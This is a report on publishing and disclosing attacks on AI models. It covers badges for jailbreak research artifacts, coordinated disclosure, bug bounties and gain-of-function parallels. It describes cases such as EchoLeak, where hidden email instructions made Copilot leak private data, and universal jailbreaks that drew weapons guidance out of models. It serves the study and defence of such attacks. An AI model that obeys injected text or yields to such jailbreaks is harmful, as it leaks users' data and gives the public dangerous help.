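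*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a team got 43 of 97 artifacts (44%) to run within an hour. Twelve were missing or lacked essential parts, and 23 needed hardware or software that the team didn't assume a typical researcher would have. The team tried the remaining 62, and 19 didn't run within the hour. Of the 43 that ran, 23 took less than ten minutes of active work.

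The 44% figure therefore partly reflects the team's equipment. Of the artifacts the team could reasonably try, 69% ran. An hour is also a short time, and someone who badly needed a particular artifact would keep trying. Mirkovic and colleagues didn't test whether the original results were right, so a broken artifact in their study isn't evidence against the paper it came from. But three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later, which suggests that a badge mostly describes the artifact as it was on the day the committee ran it.

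*Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) argues that evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but hasn't yet increased reuse. It proposes keeping the published version and letting other researchers maintain newer ones that run on shared public computers. This is a good idea for most security research, but it is riskier for jailbreaks, because volunteers who keep the attack code working on current models would also keep it working for people who want to misuse it.

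### Can a hazardous attack earn a badge?

A committee can privately check a hazardous attack, such as a jailbreak whose prompts are too dangerous to publish now. But whether the paper gets a badge depends on the conference and on what the researchers eventually release.

| What the authors do with the prompts | USENIX Security 2026 | IEEE S&P 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish them after an embargo | The committee can check them during the embargo | The committee can check them during the embargo |
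| Never make them public, but publish everything else | The authors can still apply for Functional and Reproduced | The committee can refuse badges if the public part isn't meaningful by itself |
| Never make any of the artifacts public | The authors can still apply for Functional and Reproduced if reviewers accept their reasons | The committee won't evaluate proprietary artifacts of this kind |

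Both conferences wrote their rules about permanent secrecy with proprietary material in mind, so a committee would have to decide how those rules apply to a dangerous prompt. USENIX also requires a permanent archive for the Functional and Reproduced badges. A restricted Zenodo record would seem to meet that requirement, since USENIX recommends one for sensitive artifacts.

USENIX's Available badge certifies permanent public access to the artifacts described in a paper's open-science section. If reviewers have agreed that the authors may withhold the prompts, the paper can still earn the badge if the authors list and publish the remaining files. The badge on a jailbreak paper therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack itself is available. PETS is stricter about restricted files. According to secartifacts' *Badges* page for that conference, an artifact can't earn the badge if its authors have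 to approve each request, because it isn't considered public.

Private evaluation of a really dangerous attack is risky because reviewers are anonymous, so the authors would be giving it to at least two people they can't identify. IEEE S&P also tells authors not to put tracking tools on their artifact websites, which protects reviewers' anonymity but makes a leak harder to trace. The main protection is the instruction to keep artifacts confidential, which is probably enough for a jailbreak assembled from well-known tricks, but probably not for a new universal jailbreak that gets weapons information out of a leading model.

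Authors in that position could give the committee a redacted version, as CCS suggests for peer review. The committee could then confirm that the code runs and counts successes correctly, but not that the redacted prompts work. That would justify a Functional badge at most.

### How attack papers have withheld material

The jailbreak paper *PAPILLON* (2024) divides its artifact into public and restricted parts under an open-science policy. The researchers promised to release the complete program and the scripts for measuring success rates on acceptance. They withheld the jailbreak prompts and any harmful responses, which "will only be shared with verified researchers upon request" after a strict review.

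This lets people checking the result rerun the whole experiment. It does less to prevent misuse, because the program produces jailbreak prompts, and someone who can run it doesn't need the ones the researchers withheld. Withholding them still stops people who can only copy and paste, and it keeps the harmful responses out of circulation.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) studied malicious add-ons for AI agents that other people had already put online. Following USENIX Security's policy, the researchers released their detection software and an archive of other artifacts, and wrote non-working code examples to illustrate the attacks. They withheld the addresses of the malicious add-ons. To get them, other researchers must provide a verifiable academic or industry email address, describe the intended use, promise not to pass the material on, and acknowledge the current state of the clean-up.

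Other researchers can run the detection software on the current add-on registries, but the registries keep changing, so they will get a comparable but not identical collection. Anyone who wants to check the original cases has to request them.

Attack papers on language models do get badges at USENIX Security, but mostly just the lowest one, Available. In secartifacts' *Results* for 2026, as of June, *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), which jailbreaks voice-controlled models with sound that people can't hear, has only that badge. So does *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper on indirect prompt injection. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* has both the Available and Functional badges. None of the three has Results Reproduced, but the list doesn't show whether their authors applied for it, so a missing badge doesn't mean that a committee tried the attack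 and failed. About two-thirds of the 2026 artifacts counted by ReproDB as of April also had only the Available badge.

When authors control access to withheld material, anyone who wants to check the result needs their cooperation, however long after publication. Olszewski and colleagues obtained most of the artifacts they had to request but couldn't get two, one of them because the contact address no longer existed. Authors also have an interest in who examines their work and could turn down a skeptic. Maple and colleagues suggest secure evidence repositories and third-party verification instead.

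## Does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work for AI attacks?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works fairly well for a prompt injection flaw in a particular product, because one company owns the product and can usually fix the flaw. It works much less well for jailbreaks, which may affect several companies' models, may have no complete fix, and often fall outside what those companies accept as a flaw. Some researchers who report jailbreaks have to sign open-ended confidentiality agreements, and others get no reply.

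### How the practice arose

In November 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. Administrators had no central place to report problems, so the US Defense Department's research agency funded one at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the center has since taken in reports of flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies, and published advisories once the fixes were out. No single company can suppress a report indefinitely, because the center also has it.

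Many companies still ignored private reports in the 1990s, and some researchers responded with the full disclosure that Schneier defends. Fixed deadlines were the compromise. In 2000 CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given companies 90 days since 2014. If a company releases a fix within that time, the team now waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install it. Since 2025 the team has also announced each new report within about a week, naming the product and the deadline but not describing the flaw.

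The right deadline depends partly on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious bugs to 30 days in 2027 because AI makes rediscovery more likely. The current deadline is 90 days, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. In the simple model used earlier, the chance that nobody rediscovers a flaw is e^(−λt), so if the rediscovery rate λ triples, a 30-day embargo carries the same risk as a 90-day embargo did before. The new deadline applies to flaws that Anthropic finds in other organizations' software, not to flaws that researchers report to Anthropic.

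### One software flaw from report to advisory

Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the logging program Log4j, went through all the usual steps, although the embargo failed:

1. **Private report.** On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j.
2. **Repair.** The volunteers confirmed the problem and began writing a fix.
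3. **Numbering.** Apache gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2021-44228. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same number.
4. **Advisory.** Working attack code appeared online on December 9, and Apache's fixed version and public advisory were out by the next day.
5. **Follow-up.** The first fix turned out to be incomplete, so Apache released another version within days.

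The embargo lasted only 15 days, but the advisory still told administrators which versions had the flaw and which version to install.

When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can contact them all. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes this process for AI. Experts from CERT/CC and a team that specializes in AI incidents review reports submitted through an online system called VINCE. If a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and publish an advisory, which CERT/CC calls a "vulnerability note".

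### Injection flaws in a particular product

Coordinated disclosure worked for EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May, and in June it published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, that rated the flaw critical. Aim Security then published its own account. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

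EchoLeak had most of the features of an ordinary software flaw. Microsoft controlled the product and could block the route by which the data got out, and everyone agreed that leaking private files was a failure. Customers had nothing to install, so publishing after the fix put few of them at risk. Microsoft still took about five months to fix the flaw, well past Project Zero's 90-day deadline, and the fix closed only one route. Copilot still reads instructions and other people's text together, so researchers may find more routes, and each will need its own report and fix.

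CERT/CC also treats this kind of flaw much like any other. In February 2025 it published a note on PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about data in plain language, because a prompt injection could make the tool run an attacker's code. The note appears in the same list as one about memory errors in a disk driver.

Companies also pay for such reports. Under the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, researchers can report text that hijacks a user's AI agent into leaking data or doing something harmful. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. A threshold saves the company from investigating flukes, but 50% is high for attacks that are very easy to repeat. If an injection works one time in ten and an attacker sends the same victim 20 emails, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming each email succeeds or fails independently.

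### Why jailbreaks fit less well

CERT/CC has also coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks, with mixed results. The simpler case involved only OpenAI. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC notified the company on December 16, 2024, and published its note 45 days later, on January 30. It had reproduced the jailbreak itself and, by publication, considered the problem mitigated. The note quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking the finder.

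That looks like a success, but "mitigated" is less informative here than for ordinary software. Apache's advisory listed a fixed version of Log4j, which anyone could test against the old one. The ChatGPT note gives no version number or description of what OpenAI changed, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI blocked the whole technique or only the examples it received.

The second case involved two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists seven companies. CERT/CC notified five of them on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond, Meta 38, and X only 17. CERT/CC reports that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but its page includes a statement only from DeepSeek.

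DeepSeek replied that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability, though it promised to keep improving its safeguards. Many developers share this view. A jailbreak doesn't give anyone unauthorized access to a system, and if every wording that got past a refusal received a CVE number, the catalog would soon be useless. But developers present their safeguards as protection against serious misuse, so a technique that reliably defeats them is a product failure. Assigning numbers to techniques instead of individual prompts would avoid most of the clutter, though someone would still have to decide when a variation counts as a new technique.

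Telling every affected company also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each company has a 2% chance of leaking the details during the embargo. With n companies, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The risk is 2% when one company is told, about 13% with seven and about 22% with twelve. Not telling a company is usually worse, because it can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. A coordinator can reduce the risk by first sending each company only enough to confirm the problem on its own model.

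Deadlines are the hardest part of coordinated disclosure to apply to AI attacks. If a software company misses its deadline and the flaw is published, users can at least switch the program off. Most potential victims of a jailbreak can't protect themselves this way, so publishing a powerful one before it is fixed puts the public at risk because the company was slow. Researchers therefore can't responsibly threaten to publish the whole attack, and companies that know this have less reason to hurry.

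Researchers could make a milder threat, based on Project Zero's early announcements. They could publish the date of the report, the model, the general kind of harm and whether the company had fixed the problem. Attackers would learn that the model can be broken, which is a real drawback, but customers and governments could see how long the company was taking to fix it.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

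Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. What a researcher may publish afterwards depends on which program accepts the report.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | What the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Those that produce information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from approved applicants | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
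| Anthropic's cyber program | Those that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5, from anyone | The finding, once the researcher and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks, from approved applicants | Nothing the confidentiality agreement covers, which includes all findings |
| Programs at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None | No agreed process |

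Both bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks offer large rewards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* describes a temporary contest in which the top reward went to a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions without setting off its moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 and turned the contest into an ongoing private program with rolling applications.

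OpenAI's confidentiality terms for that contest cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." Participants in the ongoing program must also sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent.

Companies have a good reason to withhold working prompts and harmful answers, but that doesn't explain why the agreements stop a researcher from revealing, after the fix, that the jailbreak existed and how long the repair took. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its flaws.

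Strict terms can also drive researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite online comments from people who objected to OpenAI's agreement, including one person working in the field who was reluctant to sign. A few comments don't show how many skilled people stay away, but Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

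Anthropic's cyber program is much more open than its weapons bounty. Anthropic announced it alongside its draft severity scale, after the government had restricted Fable 5. Researchers don't sign a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think external pressure explains the difference. The subject may also matter, since companies can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak exposes, but nobody can withdraw published instructions for a weapon. That is a reason to withhold the instructions, but the cyber program shows that Anthropic can handle reports without requiring researchers to keep quiet about everything else.

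Anthropic's ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its policy gives an email address for reporting them. In the version published on May 7, 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It also asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although Anthropic sets deadlines for everyone it sends vulnerability reports to. It is unclear whether these terms apply to someone who emails a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are outside the program.

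Google's vulnerability program divides attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts three of them, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The fourth category, getting the model to produce forbidden content, covers most jailbreaks, and Google sends those reports to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. They could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but neither tool let them describe the method they had used to get the answer. Google didn't acknowledge the reports of unsafe answers, and it doesn't guarantee any action on a legal complaint.

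SpaceXAI's bounty program directs reports of model problems to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### A deadline set by the evaluator

Researchers can also set their own disclosure terms. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on August 27, 2026, and hadn't changed it by November. Under the policy, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The 60-day limit applies to systems already available to the public.

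The policy treats most bad behavior by models, such as flattery, deception and hate speech, as "behavioral flaws" rather than security issues. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Early publication can be safer because it helps people pick a better product and gives criminals little help. Transluce puts only a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and failures that involve hacking or biological weapons, in the security category.

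It isn't entirely clear how the 60-day rule applies to a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix. Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition also requires that "a specific technical fix exists and is feasible to implement." A universal jailbreak without such a fix doesn't seem to meet that definition. If Transluce treated it as a behavioral flaw instead, the deadline wouldn't apply.

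There are several exceptions:

- Transluce can withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch.
- It can hold back some of the attack prompts, so that it can later test whether a fix works on prompts the developer hasn't seen.
- It may give no advance notice to a developer that retaliates against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for them.
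- A confidentiality agreement signed in exchange for special access can override the normal practice.

The second exception matters because a developer that receives every working prompt can block those prompts and call the jailbreak fixed, a problem that ordinary software rarely has. Testing with prompts the developer has never seen shows whether the fix covers the technique. The last exception is more worrying, because evaluators with special access are often the ones who find the most serious problems. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy in such cases, but outsiders may never learn that a problem was found.

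### What researchers do in practice

Many researchers who get past a model's safeguards don't seem to tell the developer. The 2026 version of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) covers 54 papers published since 2023 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Nine of these (17%) deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reports telling the model's developer. Another three avoided the need for a bypass by choosing models with weaker safeguards.

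The same researchers seem to follow the usual disclosure rules for ordinary software. Only one of the 54 papers found a traditional vulnerability, and its authors reported it to the vendor. In three other cases, researchers contacted AI companies about dangerous abilities they had seen in models, though they didn't report a bypass. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some researchers don't see getting past a refusal as finding a flaw.

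Happe and Cito could only count what the papers mention, and some researchers may have told a company without saying so in their paper. Nine papers is also a small sample. If a quarter of all such papers mentioned telling the company, a random nine would include none about 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹). The review covers papers on hacking agents, in which researchers bypass safeguards as a step towards another goal. Researchers who publish jailbreaks may be more careful, since the bypass is their main result.

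Across the review, about 57% of the papers mention that criminals could misuse the work, but only 15% describe a concrete measure to prevent it. Half released either the full code or prompts used in attacks. Most of the papers came out before the main security conferences introduced their 2026 ethics rules, so the review provides a baseline for judging whether those rules change anything.

Some authors have a reason for not reporting their attacks to the companies affected. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its author did not notify the companies before publishing because the successful attacks used well-known ways of framing a request, not a new technical flaw. The author also withheld the exact prompts because they could help misusers. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the reason for withholding the prompts weakens the reason for not reporting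 them. If the exact wording is useful enough to hide from the public, it would probably be useful to the companies too.

Researchers who do report can get very different responses. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, contacted the same three companies that spring:

- **Anthropic.** Rivasseau wrote to the company's user-safety address in April and again on May 20, and got no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses appeared on papers. One answered and promised to pass the report on.
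- **OpenAI.** Rivasseau filled in a form on May 20 and had a real exchange with the support team within days. The team passed the findings on to the staff responsible.
- **Google.** Rivasseau used the reporting tool inside Gemini twice on May 20 and got no reply.

This is one person's account, and a company can act on a report without answering it. Rivasseau also found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. The bounty policy of May 7 gives a separate address for that purpose, but the address does little good if researchers who look for it can't find it.

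Another, more recent complaint about Anthropic appears in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article dated December 5. A researcher claims that a jailbreak still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about it. In July, the researcher and people from CERT at Carnegie Mellon had described several ways around the safeguards. The claim is one-sided, but if accurate, the newer channels haven't solved the problem of unanswered reports.

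Developers may have a legal reason not to reply to jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people sue the company for negligence. A developer that acknowledges a jailbreak report creates such a record. There is no direct evidence that fear of lawsuits explains any of the silences above, and understaffing would produce the same result.

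### Proposals for a shared reporting system

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors including Longpre and Appel, proposes making AI flaw reporting more like software flaw reporting. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. They would also state how often the bad output appears, which a software report rarely needs. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, including companies that build products on someone else's model.

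Longpre and colleagues later surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found them inconsistent. Only three accept anonymous reports. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Companies need to know whether an attack is already public, because that makes a fix more urgent, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability program include this question. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

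The group built FLARE-AI, a free online form, to try to solve this. The form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, six of them required. It gives the reporter a machine-readable file that can be sent to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more.

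When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. Its designers had consulted 49 experts and watched security researchers use early versions, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A better form would have helped Rivasseau find the right address but wouldn't have made anyone reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade each report on a standard scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

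Those figures could be the most valuable part, because they would show which companies fix their models quickly and would not reveal any prompts. Readers would need to interpret them carefully, because a model that attracts more testers will have more reported jailbreaks even if its safeguards are better.

Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to change their own programs. They say confidentiality agreements should let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. They also say developers should publish the rules they use to grade jailbreaks, let an independent expert hear appeals, keep programs open all year, and cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI had already made its biology program ongoing in July, but it kept the confidentiality agreement.

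A serious objection to a central system, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, is that a collection of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and tracks repairs would have to store them. It would need security as good as the developers' own, and a single break-in could expose jailbreaks for every major model.

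Developers would also have influence over the organization that is supposed to judge them, because they would help write its grading scale and pay the bounties. CERT/CC avoids that problem because the US government sponsors it, but that backing may make some foreign developers reluctant to trust it. DeepSeek did answer CERT/CC in 2025, which suggests that cooperation is possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have an interest in the outcome. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks and reports them, and both have had frustrating experiences with the current system.

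The biggest weakness of coordinated disclosure is that developers can refuse to take part. CERT/CC can publish a note about a company that ignores it, but it can't make the company fix anything. Publishing repair times would add some pressure, and a law could add more. But a law that set a deadline would have to define "fixed", which for a jailbreak probably means blocking a stated share of new attempts that use the same technique.

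The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independent testing of AI systems, places duties on evaluators instead. As Transluce describes it, the standard requires evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. This makes their behavior more predictable, and a developer can see in advance how long it will have to respond. The standard can't make the developer answer, and a policy with exceptions as broad as Transluce's leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment.

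### Legal protection for researchers

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's rules, because the researcher has to ask for harmful output. Many terms of service also forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which a careful test may require, and this can deter researchers. A "safe harbor" is a developer's promise not to take legal action against people who do such testing in good faith. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer one that applies unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's published rules for testing.

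Anthropic's security bounty includes a weaker version of this protection. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against a researcher who makes a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but the company itself decides whether its critic has done so ("in our sole determination"). Under Longpre and Appel's version, the company would need some evidence of a violation before it could act. That would matter most to researchers without a university or employer to defend them.

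One objection to protecting researchers is that people caught misusing a model would claim to be researchers. A developer can guard against this by protecting only people who promptly report what they find and keep harmful outputs private. It could also require them to stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, as Anthropic's policy does for security testing. That rule is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because researchers have to try a jailbreak on many harmful requests to show that it is universal.

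A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. Possessing some kinds of evidence, such as sexual images of children, can itself be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore includes a question about such material in its first step and directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

Safe harbor, a promise not to sue, wouldn't necessarily keep a researcher's account open either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that harmful test requests often led to suspensions. Developers could let researchers register their accounts before testing. Anthropic's security bounty already requires participants to use accounts tied to HackerOne, the platform that runs the program, so the company can tell their activity from an attacker's. Registration would exclude people who want to stay anonymous, who would need another way to report what they find.

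## What do the gain-of-function disputes show about withholding methods?

The gain-of-function disputes show how hard it is to keep a method from the public while giving it to the people who need it. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two papers on H5N1 bird flu be published without their methods. Nobody found a workable way to pass the methods to health officials and other researchers, and in 2012 both papers were published in full. The US government has since concentrated on reviewing risky experiments before they start. Advance review doesn't suit most jailbreak research well, but some of the obstacles to withholding methods in 2012 are smaller for AI attacks.

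### What counts as gain-of-function research?

A gain-of-function experiment gives a virus or other organism a new property. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) point out that this includes a lot of useful work, such as making microbes produce human insulin. The disputed experiments are the small subset that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Virologists do them to prepare vaccines and to learn which changes to watch for in natural viruses.

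Dual-use research is beneficial work whose results someone could misuse. Almost any science fits that description, so in 2007 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) defined a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". It covers research reasonably expected to produce something that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Imperiale and Casadevall, who served on the board for nine years, later concluded that judging what to "reasonably" expect takes a risk assessment that most scientists and editors can't do.

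The term "gain-of-function" has also caused confusion. At a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded gain-of-function research at a laboratory in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, insisted that it had not. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the argument to two definitions. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required a special federal review. The disagreement over whether Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5 also arose from differing definitions.

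### The H5N1 papers

By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams with US government funding then produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo submitted one to *Nature*.

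According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier had already announced the result at a conference when the dispute began, and the press had repeated his description of "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns. The health department asked the NSABB for advice, but the board had no legal power to stop publication.

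On December 20, 2011, the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous and that the board did not think the benefits to science and public health justified the security risk. The board's chair said it did not intend to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need for them. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) reports that *Science* and *Nature* would accept the recommendation only if someone created a way to share the details with those people.

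In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the papers in Geneva that February. Afterwards 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier told reporters that this was the consensus "in the interest of public health", according to *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012). But *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Fauci, who ran the agency that had funded both studies, did not support it. Almost everyone else at the meeting was an influenza researcher, so its conclusion is better evidence of what the field wanted than of how dangerous the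 papers were.

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, subject to further scientific review and revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

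Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, notes that the Dutch government also invoked European export-control law before the board reviewed the revised papers. The government held that Fouchier needed an export license to send his paper to a journal abroad. He applied under protest and got the license in April 2012. Erasmus challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a license.

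### Why redaction failed

The board changed its mind for scientific reasons. The authors had added information about how well the viruses spread, and members decided that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* adds that new evidence of the work's value for monitoring natural viruses helped persuade them. The board did not elaborate on that evidence.

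The board also had to recommend publishing everything or nothing, because members learned at the March meeting that redacting the papers would trigger export controls and that sharing the details selectively was not feasible. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international way to get the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

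Part of the difficulty was legal. Under a 1985 presidential directive, US officials could either let scientists publish basic research or classify it. The teams had worked in unclassified laboratories, so classifying the research afterwards was impractical. Export controls generally don't apply to public information, but if a journal withheld the methods, an American might need a license to send them to a laboratory abroad, and laboratories in many countries work on bird flu.

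Such a system would also have been a lot of work to run, because someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, verify applicants' identities, and keep doing both for as long as the details stayed dangerous. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still proposed secure platforms of this kind.

The review also came very late, after the experiments were finished and the public knew they had worked. The board had to hold its discussions in secret, and Ehrlich describes leaks and false assumptions that members couldn't correct without breaking confidentiality. Ehrlich thinks the funding agency should have noticed the risk while the teams were designing the experiments, and that there should have been a plan for communicating any surprising results.

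Nobody tried withholding the methods, so none of this shows that doing so would have failed to prevent misuse. A third of the board still voted against publishing Fouchier's methods after learning that redaction was impossible. The episode does show that a recommendation to withhold part of a paper is useless unless somebody has agreed to look after that part.

### A toxin that turned out to be less dangerous

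In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did withhold data from a paper on a new botulinum toxin that, according to the paper, existing antitoxins could not neutralize. The editors published it without the toxin's genetic sequence, which would have let people make the toxin with standard techniques. They promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote was available.

Other researchers then could not verify the finding or start work on an antidote. When some of them eventually tested the toxin, the existing antitoxins did neutralize it. Imperiale and Casadevall consider the decision responsible, given what the editors knew, but note that it delayed the discovery of the mistake.

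This case is the closest biological parallel to a jailbreak that researchers call too dangerous to publish. The editors withheld details because of a claim about how dangerous the toxin was, and the secrecy kept others from checking that claim. If one independent laboratory had tested the toxin before publication, the editors might have had no reason to withhold anything.

Journals also can't withhold papers that authors never send them. Imperiale and Casadevall note that biologists can now post a paper on a preprint server before any review, or pay a predatory journal to print it. When editors do get to decide, they have usually chosen to publish. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that most life-science journals have no written policy on dual-use risks. It also lists several disputed papers that reviewers eventually cleared for publication, including one on reconstructing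 the 1918 influenza virus.

### Should the experiments happen at all?

By 2014 the argument was mostly about accidents. US government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain an enhanced virus. Withholding a paper's methods can't stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it.

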